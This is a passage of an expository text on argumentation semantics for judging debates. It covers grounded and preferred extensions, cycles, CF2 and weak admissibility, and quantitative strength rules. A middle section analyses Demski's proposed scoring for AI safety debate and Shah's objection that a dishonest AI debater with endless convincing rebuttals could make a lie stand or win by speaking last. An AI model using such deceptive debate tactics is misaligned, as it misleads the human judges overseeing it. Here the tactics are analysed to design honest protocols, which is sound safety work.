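To see why, consider a chain of rebuttals that gains two arguments for each step a given program runs. If the program stops, the chain ends after an even number of rebuttals, so $A_0$ is in the grounded extension. If the program never stops, the chain is endless and $A_0$ is not in the grounded extension. A general method for confirming non-acceptance could therefore confirm, for any program that never stops, that it never stops, which is known to be impossible. Xu and Luo use a similar construction to show that the same limit applies to whether the grounded extension contains any arguments.

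The word "general" matters because particular cases can be easy. For example, anyone who knows the rule behind the plain endless chain can see immediately that every argument in it has an attacker.

Credulous acceptance has the opposite asymmetry. Under the complete and stable semantics, a finite search can confirm that an argument belongs to no extension, but no general procedure can confirm that it belongs to one. In the chain with the self-attacking objection, finding that objection shows that $A_0$ is unacceptable, but searching a million statements without finding one would not show that $A_0$ is acceptable.

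These results depend on the limit on attackers. Without it, according to Andrews and San Mauro, grounded acceptance is so hard to decide that no finite computation yields useful evidence either way.

If the statements in a real debate have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a long enough exchange would have to repeat one. But there are so many that no judge could go through them all. In practice, a judge can recognise a completed defence but can't always tell whether an unfinished one will ever be completed.

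### Demski's case for debate

A debater who could reply forever might still stop if replying hurt its score. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, proposed a scoring rule meant to have this effect. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into parts that are easy to check. Arguments for AI debate had usually relied on this idea, and Demski wanted an argument that did not.

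The starting point is a problem described by Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher. If an AI system searches through a huge number of options for the one that looks best to a person, it may find one that is terrible in a way the person doesn't notice. Demski's argument for using debate against this has three steps:

1. **Bad proposals have defeaters.** A defeater is an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong. Armstrong had suggested that there is always a way to explain to people why a terrible outcome is terrible. It is hard to say what it would mean for an outcome to violate people's values if nobody could ever explain to them how.
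2. **Bad defeaters have defeaters.** An AI system trained to find objections could learn to produce convincing objections to anything, including good proposals. So Demski also assumes that if an objection is bad, there is an explanation of why it's bad. The same must hold for bad objections to objections, and so on at every level.
3. **Honest players concede.** If a bad argument always has a defeater, a player who uses one against a capable and honest opponent will lose the next exchange. A player with nothing good left to say should therefore give up.

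The first two steps are assumptions, and Demski says that Armstrong's hypothesis "isn't clearly true or false". These assumptions guarantee a good reply to every bad argument, but the judge could still find a bad reply to a good argument convincing.

In the proposed game, one player makes a proposal and the two sides then take turns. The debate ends when neither side has more to say, or it may end by chance after any turn. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A player who seems to have defeated the previous argument gets 1 point, and the player who made that argument loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

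In Demski's example, someone who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. This also convinces the judge, and the second AI concedes. Both finish on −1, even though the kitten proposal has survived. The second AI would have done better to concede at the start.

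### Why a defeat costs two points

The larger penalty is there to cancel the advantage of the last word. Suppose a player has run out of honest replies but can think of a fake one that will convince the judge for now. Let $p$ be the chance that the debate ends immediately afterwards, and suppose that if it continues, the opponent will expose the fake. If a defeat cost only 1 point, the player's expected score from lying would be

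$$1 - (1-p) = p,$$

which is always better than the 0 points for conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, it is

$$1 - 2(1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is less than one half. Conceding is then the better choice, as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

Demski scores each statement separately because a single verdict at the end gives a losing player no reason to stop. In a zero-sum debate, such a player is certain to lose by conceding, but might win by attacking every honest argument and hoping to speak last. With separate scores, having lied earlier doesn't make lying again more attractive.

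Vojtech Kovarik had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar analysis. He argued that the payoffs must be zero-sum because debaters might otherwise gain by not pointing out each other's flaws. Demski's game does have this weakness. Each successful attack lowers the players' combined score by 1 point, so together they do best if neither ever objects. Demski compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma and admits that a player who doubts the opponent's honesty may sensibly resign early. Honest players also concede quickly when they hear a good proposal, so a short debate could result from either honesty or fear of a dishonest opponent.

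### If a dishonest player can argue forever

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the essay. Suppose every argument, even an honest one, has a rebuttal that will convince the judge. A first player could open with a lie. The second player knows what is wrong with it, but expects the first to have a convincing comeback. Objecting would then score $1 - 2 = -1$, so the second player concedes and the lie stands. If we ignore the chance that the debate stops before the comeback, objecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful comeback is below one half. Demski agreed that this was "a pretty high bar".

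Shah also argued that no other way of scoring the judge's reactions would solve the problem. Players can learn that honesty is safer if honest arguments sometimes have no convincing rebuttal. But if every argument has one, nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest play, so honesty can't be the only equilibrium (a way of playing that neither side can improve on alone). Shah expected that either the second player would concede whatever the first had said, or whoever spoke last would win. The same problem appears in the endless chain if the even-numbered arguments are honest and the odd-numbered ones dishonest. Each set is a stable extension, and the judge can't use the arrows to choose between them.

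Demski conceded the point in a note he added to the essay. He accepted that if a dishonest player can argue forever, a human judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He also admitted that the essay gives little reason to prefer scoring that isn't zero-sum.

The two still disagreed about what to assume instead. Shah preferred to assume that convincing dishonest replies eventually run out. If they always run out before the turn limit, the honest player gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. If a few chains of rebuttal never end, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that a clever enough opponent could always find a convincing dishonest reply, but that such replies are harder to find during training than honest ones. That might be enough to train honest debaters, but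 it is a poor basis for a settled verdict, because a more capable debater could reopen any question.

Demski also showed how a false claim could have an endless defence. An honest player shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into simpler steps. The opponent answers that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 is one more than 2. If challenged on 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can argue the same way from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever. Each step follows from the next, but the mistake is always one step further on. The trick works only if the debate stays on the opponent's argument and away from the honest player's, which is short and easy to check.

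In response, Shah proposed making each player dispute a specific claim in the other's case. If the honest player's case is a finite tree of claims and the judge can check the claims at its ends, every round brings the debate closer to one of those ends, where the honest player wins. Demski accepted this argument for debates with such a rule. If there is a turn limit, though, the tree must be shallow enough to fit within it, and Shah doubted that every question has a tree that shallow. Even a tree that fits may take the honest player far too long to search, a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later tried to reduce with their prover-estimator protocol. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

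## Cycles of attack

A debate can also go on forever with only two arguments if the rules allow repetition. Suppose the coder answers D ("the lock is released early on errors") with a new argument, E ("the lock is held until the write finishes, even on errors"). E contradicts D, so if the judge has no reason to trust one debater's reading of the code over the other's, D and E attack each other. The reviewer can then keep answering E with D, and the coder can keep answering D with E.

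### A deadlock in the patch debate

Before E arrived, the grounded extension was $\{B, D\}$. Now every argument has an attacker, so $F(\emptyset) = \emptyset$ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions:

- $\{D, B\}$. D attacks E and C, and by attacking C it defends B.
- $\{E, C, A\}$. E attacks D, which defends C, and C attacks B, which defends A.

Both are also stable. Because D and E attack each other, the result is only a draw. If only E had attacked D, the parity rule would have restored A and the coder would have won.

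A cautious judge, who accepts only what is in every preferred extension, accepts nothing here. This judge would say that the coder hasn't shown the patch to be safe and that the reviewer hasn't established the objection. A permissive judge, who accepts whatever is in at least one preferred extension, would call A tenable, but would have to say the same of B, which attacks it. Prakken calls such arguments defensible, as opposed to justified or overruled. Under the grounded semantics they are also called zombie arguments, because they are not alive but can still do harm. For example, D is not accepted, but it keeps C from being accepted.

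If the judge has to name a winner, a cautious judge, who rejects any patch not shown to be safe, will decide a draw in favor of the reviewer, while a permissive judge will decide it in favor of the coder. Either debater can easily force a draw by flatly contradicting the other, so a judge should look for a way to break the tie. In this case, reading the error-handling code would probably be enough.

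Preferences can also break a tie. *Breaking the Cycle* (Müller, Istenič Urh and colleagues, 2024) considers a group whose members each rank the arguments. The group merges the rankings into one, then deletes any attack in a cycle that goes against the merged ranking. If the group ranks D above E, E's attack on D is deleted and the reviewer wins. But the paper also has broad impossibility results, and merging rankings has a well-known obstacle. Even if three judges each rank three options consistently, the majority preferences can form another cycle, with the first option preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

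### Reporting the deadlock

*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that can report a deadlock without picking a winner. It stores a company's dealings with a client in three separate memories, one each for the client relationship, risk management and financial planning. When a user asks a question, a language model answers it from the standpoint of each of these goals, and may then attack each answer from the other two standpoints. A program computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph. If the extension contains one answer, the system gives that answer. If it contains several, the system combines them. If it contains none, the system presents all the answers, along with the reasons for the attacks.

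Sadowski and Chudziak tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four questions and eight observations about one client. On how to prepare for a quarterly review, the three answers all attacked one another, so the grounded extension was empty. Each answer defended itself by attacking both its attackers, so each formed its own preferred extension. The system told the user that the three recommendations conflicted and that it couldn't choose without knowing the team's priority. On the client's current risk exposure, nothing attacked the risk-management answer, and it defeated the other two.

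This is a demonstration, and Sadowski and Chudziak don't claim that the system outperforms simpler ones or helps people decide. Its weak point is the language model's choice of attacks, because the graph omits any conflict the model misses. They give "Was the Meridian renewal a success?" as an example of a question on which the system should report a conflict. Yet when they asked a similar question, whether a discount for the same client had been a good decision, the model generated no attacks and the system merged the three answers.

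### Odd cycles

In the patch debate, the cycle has two arguments, and a judge could consistently take either side. If a cycle has an odd number of arguments, a judge cannot consistently take any side unless an argument outside the cycle attacks one inside it.

The shortest odd cycle is an argument that attacks itself. In Prakken's version of the liar paradox, Dutch monks tend to tell the truth, so Hendrik, a Dutch monk, is presumably truthful. But Hendrik claims to be a liar. The argument that he is a liar because he says so undermines its own premise that he can be believed. This argument can't be in, because it attacks itself and would then have an attacker that is in. It can't be out either, because an argument is out only if some attacker is in, so it has to be undecided.

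For a longer example, suppose three automated reviewers file reports on the patch. Report K says that L is unreliable, L says that M is unreliable, and M says that K is unreliable. If K is in, then L is out, so M is in, so K is out. If K is out, then M is in, so L is out, so K is in. Both assumptions lead to a contradiction, so all three reports are undecided and there is no stable extension.

The only preferred extension is the empty set. A set that defends K must attack M, and only L attacks M. But K attacks L, so no conflict-free set can contain both K and L. Dvořák and Gaggl (2012) observe that arguments in an odd cycle defend their own attacker. Here, K defends M by attacking L, and M attacks K.

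Both kinds of cycle leave the grounded extension empty if nothing outside them has been accepted. A system like Sadowski and Chudziak's would therefore present all three reports as alternatives, as it did with the answers about the quarterly review, even though each of those answers could defend itself and none of these reports can. To tell the cases apart, the program would also need to compute the preferred extensions.

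In *Dilemmas and paradoxes*, Bench-Capon (2016) interprets even cycles as dilemmas and odd cycles as paradoxes, and argues that the preferred semantics is right to treat them differently. This fits Hendrik's claim well. Whether it fits the three reports depends on what "unreliable" means, which the graph does not show. The reports are a paradox if an unreliable report is always false and a reliable one always true. But if an unreliable report is merely one that nobody should trust, K could be right and the other two wrong.

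An odd cycle can also affect arguments outside it. Adding one self-attacking argument to a debate, unconnected to the others, removes every stable extension. The preferred semantics isn't affected by an unconnected self-attacking argument, but it can give a questionable result when that argument attacks another. At the end of his 1995 paper, Dung gave the example of an argument that attacks both itself and a second argument. The only preferred extension is empty, although Dung noted that one can argue the second argument should be acceptable. In a debate, this would let a side block an argument it can't refute by raising a self-contradictory objection. A careful judge would refuse to record such an objection as an attack, but would have to read its content to recognize the contradiction. Prakken likewise thinks that a proper analysis of self-defeat requires looking inside the arguments.

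### What the length of a cycle determines

Two general results about finite frameworks explain the difference.

**Without odd cycles, every preferred extension is stable.** Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Coherence in Finite Argument Systems*, call a framework coherent if its preferred and stable extensions coincide. To see why the absence of odd cycles is enough, suppose a preferred extension $E$ is not stable. Then some arguments, which we call the leftovers, are neither in $E$ nor attacked by it.

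1. Every leftover has an attacker among the leftovers. Otherwise $E$ would defend it and could be enlarged by adding it.
2. Following attackers backwards, we eventually reach a group of leftovers in which attacks lead from each argument to every other, and which no leftover outside the group attacks.
3. Any two paths from one member of the group to another have lengths of the same parity. If one were odd and one even, adding a path back to the start would make one of the two round trips odd, and an odd round trip always contains an odd cycle.
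4. The group therefore splits into two halves, with attacks running only from one half to the other. Each half attacks all its attackers within the group, and $E$ already attacks any attackers that are not leftovers.
5. So $E$ could add either half and remain admissible, which contradicts the assumption that $E$ is maximal.

In the patch debate, D and E are the two halves. The judge can choose either, and the choice settles everything else.

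**A framework without even cycles has only one preferred extension.** *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) lists these frameworks among those for which acceptance is easy to compute. Let $G$ be the grounded extension, and suppose that some complete extension $E$ contains an argument X that is not in $G$. Since $G$ doesn't defend X, X has an attacker Y that $G$ doesn't attack. But $E$ is admissible, so some member of $E$ attacks Y, and that member can't be in $G$ either. The same reasoning applies to that member and to each one found this way, and because the framework is finite, the sequence must eventually repeat an argument and form a cycle. Every step goes between a member of $E$ and an argument outside $E$, so the cycle has even length. If there are no even cycles, $G$ is therefore the only complete extension, and so the only preferred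 one.

Cautious and permissive judges can disagree only if the framework contains an even cycle, and a preferred extension can leave arguments undecided only if the framework contains an odd cycle. Both results apply to a framework with no cycles, which gives another proof that all the semantics agree there.

Neither condition is necessary. The six attacks in the quarterly review example include odd cycles through all three answers, yet every preferred extension is stable because each answer attacks both of the others. Dung's quarrel about negotiations has an even cycle but only one preferred extension.

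### When both sides of a tie lead to the same verdict

Sometimes a judge may not need to break a tie. Go back to the start of the patch debate, where B ("no test covers concurrent writes") attacks A, and suppose there are two different replies to B:

- X: "the service runs a single thread, so two writes never overlap".
- Y: "the service runs several threads, but the database makes their writes wait in line".

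X and Y can't both be true, so they attack each other, and both attack B. The preferred extensions are $\{X, A\}$ and $\{Y, A\}$. Whichever reply the judge believes, B is out and A is in, so A is sceptically accepted under the preferred semantics. Under the grounded semantics, every argument is undecided because each has an attacker. Prakken calls A a floating argument because its status rests on an unresolved conflict.

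Whether to accept A is disputed because the doctor's case and the criminal court's case have the same graph, yet prescribing antibiotics seemed right and convicting on contradictory testimony seemed wrong. For Prakken, a floating argument is justified in a different sense from an ordinary reinstated one. An ordinary reinstated argument has a defender that is itself justified, whereas both of A's possible defenders are merely defensible.

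Floating acceptance is safe when one of the two conflicting arguments must be right. The mutual attack between X and Y means only that they can't both be right. In the medical case the bacteria are of type X or type Y, so one argument must be right, but in the criminal case both witnesses could be wrong. The patch is more like the criminal case, because the service could run several threads without the database making writes wait, and then both replies fail and B stands. A judge who accepted A would be assuming, without argument, that this third possibility can be ruled out. If the coder has an argument that rules it out, the coder should state it. "Writes never overlap, whichever design is in use" would be a new attack on B, and if it went unanswered, even the grounded semantics would accept A.

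If the coder gave both replies, there is a further reason for caution, because the judge then knows that at least one of the coder's statements is false. Whether people accept floating arguments is an empirical question.

### Treating all cycles alike

The case for changing the preferred semantics begins with its unequal treatment of cycles of different lengths. In *The cf2 argumentation semantics revisited*, Gaggl and Woltran (2013) imagine three agents in a ring, each disagreeing with the next. The preferred semantics accepts none of them. If a fourth agent joins the ring, it allows two outcomes, each accepting two agents. It is hard to see why the number of agents should matter so much.

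The CF2 semantics, which Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin introduced in 2003, removes this difference by working through a framework one component at a time. Two arguments belong to the same component if attacks lead from each to the other, directly or through other arguments. An argument on no cycle is a component by itself. A set $S$ is a CF2 extension under the following rules:

- If the framework has a single component, $S$ must be a maximal conflict-free set, meaning that no argument can join it without creating an internal attack.
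- If there are several components, take each component in turn and delete any arguments that $S$ attacks from outside it. The part of $S$ inside the component must be a CF2 extension of what remains.

Deleting arguments can break a component into smaller ones, in which case the same rules apply again.

The three reports K, L and M form one component, and its maximal conflict-free sets are $\{K\}$, $\{L\}$ and $\{M\}$, so CF2 lets a judge believe any one of them. Suppose that report M also describes a bug, and so attacks N, the claim that the patch is safe. N is a component by itself and is excluded only if $S$ contains M. The CF2 extensions are $\{K, N\}$, $\{L, N\}$ and $\{M\}$, so N is credulously but not sceptically accepted. If N's only attacker is instead an argument that attacks itself, that attacker can never be in $S$, and the only extension contains N.

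To get these results, CF2 gives up admissibility and reinstatement. The set $\{K, N\}$ is not admissible because M attacks both K and N, and neither attacks M back. It also violates reinstatement because K defends M against its only attacker, yet M is not in the set. According to Gaggl and Woltran, admissibility is crucial in some systems that build arguments from a store of logical statements, so giving it up has consequences beyond a few puzzling examples.

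CF2 also changes verdicts that weren't in dispute. In a ring of six arguments, the preferred semantics allows two extensions, each containing every other argument. CF2 adds three more, each consisting of two arguments on opposite sides of the ring. These pairs are maximal conflict-free sets, but neither argument in a pair is defended against its attacker. *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* (2012) makes a broader form of this objection. It agrees that the old treatment of cycles needs replacing, but calls CF2 "overkill" for breaking loops and finds its use of maximal conflict-free sets somewhat arbitrary.

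### Covering as much as possible

Stage semantics builds on stable extensions, which contain or attack every argument. When no stable extension exists, stage extensions come as close as possible. The range of a set is the set together with every argument it attacks. A conflict-free set is a stage extension if no other conflict-free set has a strictly larger range that includes the whole range of the first.

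For the three reports, the range of $\{K\}$ is $\{K, L\}$, that of $\{L\}$ is $\{L, M\}$ and that of $\{M\}$ is $\{M, K\}$. None of these ranges contains another, so $\{K\}$, $\{L\}$ and $\{M\}$ are all stage extensions, as they are under CF2. The range of a stable extension includes every argument, so if a framework has any stable extensions, they are its only stage extensions. The ring of six therefore still has its two usual outcomes.

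Stage semantics has a serious drawback for judging debates. Dvořák and Gaggl (2014), in *Stage Semantics and the SCC-recursive Schema for Argumentation Semantics*, give an example with three arguments. Nothing attacks $p$, which attacks $q$. The arguments $q$ and $r$ attack each other, and $r$ also attacks itself. The stage extensions are $\{p\}$, with range $\{p, q\}$, and $\{q\}$, with range $\{q, r\}$. A judge could therefore accept $q$ and disregard $p$, an objection that nobody has answered, just because $q$ attacks the self-attacking argument $r$.

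Dvořák and Gaggl's remedy, stage2, keeps CF2's division into components but uses stage extensions instead of maximal conflict-free sets whenever only one component is left. In the example, $p$ comes first and removes $q$, so $\{p\}$ is the only extension. In the ring of six, only the two usual extensions remain. *SCF2* (2019) presents CF2 and stage2 as the same procedure with different rules for a single component. Stage2 avoids the worst results of both CF2 and stage semantics, but a judge who uses it can still believe K without any answer to M.

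### Ignoring attackers that defeat themselves

In *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*, Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020) took up Dung's question about self-defeat. They proposed that a set of arguments needs to answer only attackers that could themselves be accepted.

To make this precise, they define the reduct of a framework for a set $E$ as what remains after removing $E$ and everything $E$ attacks. A set $E$ is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and none of its attackers belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct. This definition is recursive, but the recursion ends in a finite framework because the empty set, having no attackers, always qualifies, and the reduct for any other set is smaller than the original framework. A weakly preferred extension is a maximal weakly admissible set.

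Suppose Z attacks both itself and N. The reduct for $\{N\}$ contains only Z. Since $\{Z\}$ isn't conflict-free, the only weakly admissible set in the reduct is the empty set. $\{N\}$ is therefore weakly admissible despite Z's attack.

None of the three reports is accepted. K attacks L, so the reduct for $\{K\}$ contains only M, which now has no attackers. This makes $\{M\}$ weakly admissible in the reduct, and since M attacks K, $\{K\}$ fails. $\{L\}$ and $\{M\}$ fail for the same reason. But if M attacks N, the reduct for $\{N\}$ is the whole ring of reports, which has no weakly admissible set except the empty one, so M's attack does not prevent N from being accepted.

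The table compares the proposals on these examples.

| Semantics | K, L and M | N, if M attacks it | N, if a self-attacker attacks it | Ring of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | never accepted | not accepted | not accepted | 2 extensions |
| CF2 | one in each extension | in 2 of 3 extensions | accepted | 5 extensions |
| Stage | one in each extension | in 2 of 3 extensions | accepted | 2 extensions |
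| Stage2 | one in each extension | in 2 of 3 extensions | accepted | 2 extensions |
| Weakly preferred | never accepted | accepted | accepted | 2 extensions |

Weak admissibility changes less of Dung's theory than CF2 does. Every admissible set is also weakly admissible, and deleting self-attacking arguments never changes the result. *Comparing Weak Admissibility Semantics to their Dung-style Counterparts* (Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht, 2020) shows that weakly preferred and preferred extensions are the same in any framework without odd cycles, so the ring of six keeps its two extensions.

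Under weak admissibility, there may be no single most cautious verdict. The weak version of the grounded extension need not be unique, and one of Baumann and colleagues' examples has two, with no argument in common. Without odd cycles it is unique, but Baumann and colleagues prove that it then contains exactly the arguments that belong to every preferred extension, which include floating arguments. In the example with the two replies about threads, even $\{A\}$ alone is weakly admissible, because B cannot be accepted once X and Y are present. A judge who thinks that contradictory witnesses shouldn't lead to a conviction would have to reject even the most cautious version of this theory.

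The other contested result is that N is accepted when M attacks it. An alternative called cogency compares two sets of arguments at a time, ignoring everything outside them. One set beats another if it is admissible in this small framework and the other isn't, and a set is cogent if no set beats it. *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa* (Bodanza, 2025) proves the claim in its title. A set containing a self-attacker can't beat $\{N\}$, because it isn't conflict-free. But $\{M\}$ does beat $\{N\}$, since M attacks N and nothing in the comparison attacks M. So cogency treats self-attackers as harmless, but not attackers from a longer odd cycle.

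For the patch, cogency seems the safer choice. Report M describes a bug, and a dispute among three reviewers about who is reliable is a poor reason to ignore it. If the three reports formed a true paradox, dismissing M would be more reasonable. The acceptance of N is also fragile. If someone discredits L, for instance by showing that it was based on the wrong version of the code, M has no attacker left. M is then in and N is out, even though the new argument isn't about the patch's safety or the bug.

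These results apply to frameworks in which attack is the only relation. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends weak admissibility to a setting where assumptions can also support one another, and accepting some assumptions requires accepting whatever they support. Self-attackers still can't discredit the assumptions they attack, but they discredit the assumptions that support them, so deleting a self-attacker can change the verdict.

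## Verdicts expressed as degrees of strength

The semantics described so far label an argument in, out or undecided, so a single rebuttal can take a claim from full acceptance to full rejection. Quantitative frameworks instead give every argument a strength between 0 and 1. They record supports as well as attacks, so a second reason to think the patch is safe can count in A's favor.

### From base strength to final strength

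A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation and a base strength for each argument. "Bipolar" means that it has both attacks and supports. The base strength $\tau(a)$ is the credibility of argument $a$ on its own. A rule then computes the final strength $\sigma(a)$ from $\tau(a)$ and the final strengths of $a$'s direct attackers and supporters. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) splits such rules into two steps. The first combines the attackers and supporters into one number, and the second uses that number to raise or lower the base strength.

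Antonio Rago and colleagues introduced one widely used rule, DF-QuAD, in 2016. It combines the attackers of $a$ into a single attacking force:

$$v^-_a = 1 - \prod_{b\ \text{attacks}\ a} (1 - \sigma(b))$$

This is also the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. The supporting force $v^+_a$ uses the same formula with supporters, and either force is 0 if there is nothing to combine. Then

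$$\sigma(a) = \begin{cases} \tau(a)\,\bigl(1 - (v^-_a - v^+_a)\bigr) & \text{if } v^-_a \geq v^+_a \\ \tau(a) + (1 - \tau(a))\,(v^+_a - v^-_a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The quadratic energy model, from 2018, adds strengths up. Let $E_a$ be the total strength of $a$'s supporters minus the total strength of its attackers, and let $h(x) = x^2/(1+x^2)$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

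$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a) - \tau(a)\,h(-E_a) + (1 - \tau(a))\,h(E_a).$$

The two rules can give considerably different final strengths. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. The claim that AI's effect on employment is uncertain has base strength 0.5. One argument of strength 0.9 attacks it, and two arguments of strengths 0.1 and 0.2 support it. Under DF-QuAD, the attacking force is 0.9 and the supporting force is 0.28, so the claim's final strength is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.62) = 0.19$. Under quadratic energy, it is 0.37.

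Alfano and colleagues criticize both rules. Under DF-QuAD, a lone attacker of strength 1 reduces its target to 0, whatever the target's base strength. But if the target has base strength 1, adding a second such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 brings it back to 1. Under quadratic energy, only the difference between the total strengths of attackers and supporters matters. Two attackers of strength 1 therefore reduce a claim from 1 to 0.2, and so do 102 such attackers against 100 supporters of strength 1, although the second dispute is almost evenly balanced.

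### The patch debate in numbers

In a single chain, each argument has at most one attacker and no supporters, so DF-QuAD multiplies an argument's base strength by one minus its attacker's strength. Suppose all four arguments in the patch debate have base strength 0.5. A starts at 0.5, and B's attack halves it to 0.25. C then halves B's strength to 0.25, so A rises to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.375$. D weakens C, which strengthens B and lowers A to 0.3125.

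| Last statement | Label of A | DF-QuAD, base 0.5 | DF-QuAD, base 0.9 | DF-QuAD, base 1 | Quadratic energy, base 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | in | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | out | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | in | 0.375 | 0.819 | 1 | 0.431 |
| D | out | 0.3125 | 0.163 | 0 | 0.422 |
| Limit as the chain grows | | 0.333 | 0.474 | none | 0.424 |

To find the limit under DF-QuAD, let every base strength be $w$ and let $s_n$ be the strength of the first claim after $n$ rebuttals. The first claim's attacker begins a chain with one rebuttal fewer, so

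$$s_{n+1} = w(1 - s_n).$$

The only value that this leaves unchanged is $s^* = w/(1+w)$. Subtracting it from both sides gives

$$s_{n+1} - s^* = -w\,(s_n - s^*).$$

Each rebuttal therefore moves the claim's strength to the other side of $s^*$ and multiplies its distance from $s^*$ by $w$. The $n$th rebuttal changes the strength by $w^{n+1}$. If $w$ is below 1, these changes shrink towards zero and the strength approaches $s^* = w/(1+w)$. If $w = 1$, the strength alternates between 1 and 0, as under the parity rule.

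### Turning a strength into a verdict

A judge who has to accept or reject the patch still needs a threshold. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe a system, Qnt-Arg, that accepts a claim if its final strength is at least 0.5. By that standard, A is rejected once B attacks it, and it stays rejected after C rebuts B, because A's strength is then only 0.375. C only halves B's strength, so B still weakens A.

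If all the base strengths are equal, A passes the threshold after C only when they are about 0.65 or higher. Even then, A eventually falls below the threshold as the chain grows, because its strength approaches $w/(1+w)$, which is less than one half for every $w$ below 1. At 0.9, each of the first 27 rebuttals reverses the verdict, and after that A stays rejected whoever speaks last. The system is therefore biased against any claim that attracts a long dispute, unless the claim also has supporters. In the patch debate with base strengths of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.5 would raise A from 0.3125 to 0.5625, even though nobody has answered D.

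*Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) defines terms for tracking a claim as a dialogue grows. A claim is safe if its strength meets the threshold at every stage, and live if it does so at the end. It fluctuates each time its strength crosses the threshold. If every argument has a base strength of 0.5, A is safe for a threshold of 0.2. For a threshold of 0.3, A's strength falls below the threshold when B arrives, then rises above it when C arrives and stays there. But for a threshold of exactly 1/3, every rebuttal reverses the verdict, however long the chain grows, because A's strength alternates above and below 1/3 as it converges to it. Convergence therefore guarantees a stable verdict only if the limit differs from the threshold.

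All this assumes the debaters keep to one chain. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a claim cannot fluctuate if new arguments never attack or support old ones, but such arguments don't affect the claim anyway. They also give a small graph in which steadily strengthening one argument first raises a claim's strength and then lowers it, which makes the effect of a new argument hard to predict.

Debaters can also exploit the arithmetic by repeating themselves. If B is unanswered, A has strength 0.25. If the reviewer rephrases B and the judge records it as a second attacker, A drops to 0.125. In Dung's theory a duplicate attack makes no difference, as long as every reply to the original also attacks the copy. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles repetition by comparing the wording of arguments and discarding near-duplicates before computing strengths.

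### Cycles that keep swinging

If the graph has no cycles, a program can compute every strength in one pass, starting from the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. A cycle has no such starting point, so the usual method is to set every argument to its base strength, update all the strengths at once, and repeat until they stop changing.

The strengths may never stop changing. For example, D and E, the contradictory statements about the lock, attack each other. If both have base strength 1, then under DF-QuAD each one's new strength is one minus the other's old strength. They go from (1, 1) to (0, 0), then back to (1, 1), and so on forever.

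Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, replaces these jumps with gradual movement. Each strength moves towards the value that the rule prescribes, at a speed equal to the remaining gap. For D this gives

$$\frac{ds_D}{dt} = (1 - s_E) - s_D,$$

and likewise for E. Because the two start equal, they stay equal, so both follow $s(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2t}$ and settle at (0.5, 0.5). The original method is the same process in steps of length 1, which are long enough to overshoot.

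DF-QuAD leaves any two strengths that add up to 1 unchanged, so (0.5, 0.5) is one of many solutions. Others include (1, 0) and (0, 1), which correspond to the two preferred extensions. The continuous version reaches a tie because it starts with D and E tied. The result expresses the deadlock as a number but gives the judge no reason to prefer D or E.

If D and E both have base strength $w < 1$, even simultaneous updating converges, and both end at $w/(1+w)$. The endless chain converges to the same value, as do the three reports K, L and M and a single argument that attacks itself. The rule uses only the strengths of an argument's direct neighbors, so it treats odd and even cycles alike. However, a self-attacking argument with base strength 0.5 ends with strength 1/3, so it still weakens any other argument it attacks.

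### When convergence is certain

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that every rule meeting their basic requirements converges on graphs without cycles. They also proved that no such rule converges on all graphs if it adds up the strengths of attackers and supporters, as quadratic energy does. Their counterexample for quadratic energy has two arguments with base strengths 1 and 0, each of which attacks itself and supports the other. Both strengths move to 0.5 after one update, return to 1 and 0 after the next, and keep alternating. Quadratic energy always converges if no argument has more than one incoming relation, but each argument in this example has two.

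Potyka derived a similar condition for DF-QuAD. It requires that, for every argument, the total number of attackers and supporters times the larger of $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$ is at most some $\lambda < 1$. Each update then multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\lambda$, so the strengths converge to the same values from any starting point. When D and E both have base strength 0.5, the error is below 0.001 after ten updates. But an argument with two attackers cannot meet the condition, because the larger of $\tau$ and $1 - \tau$ is at least one half, which makes the product at least 1.

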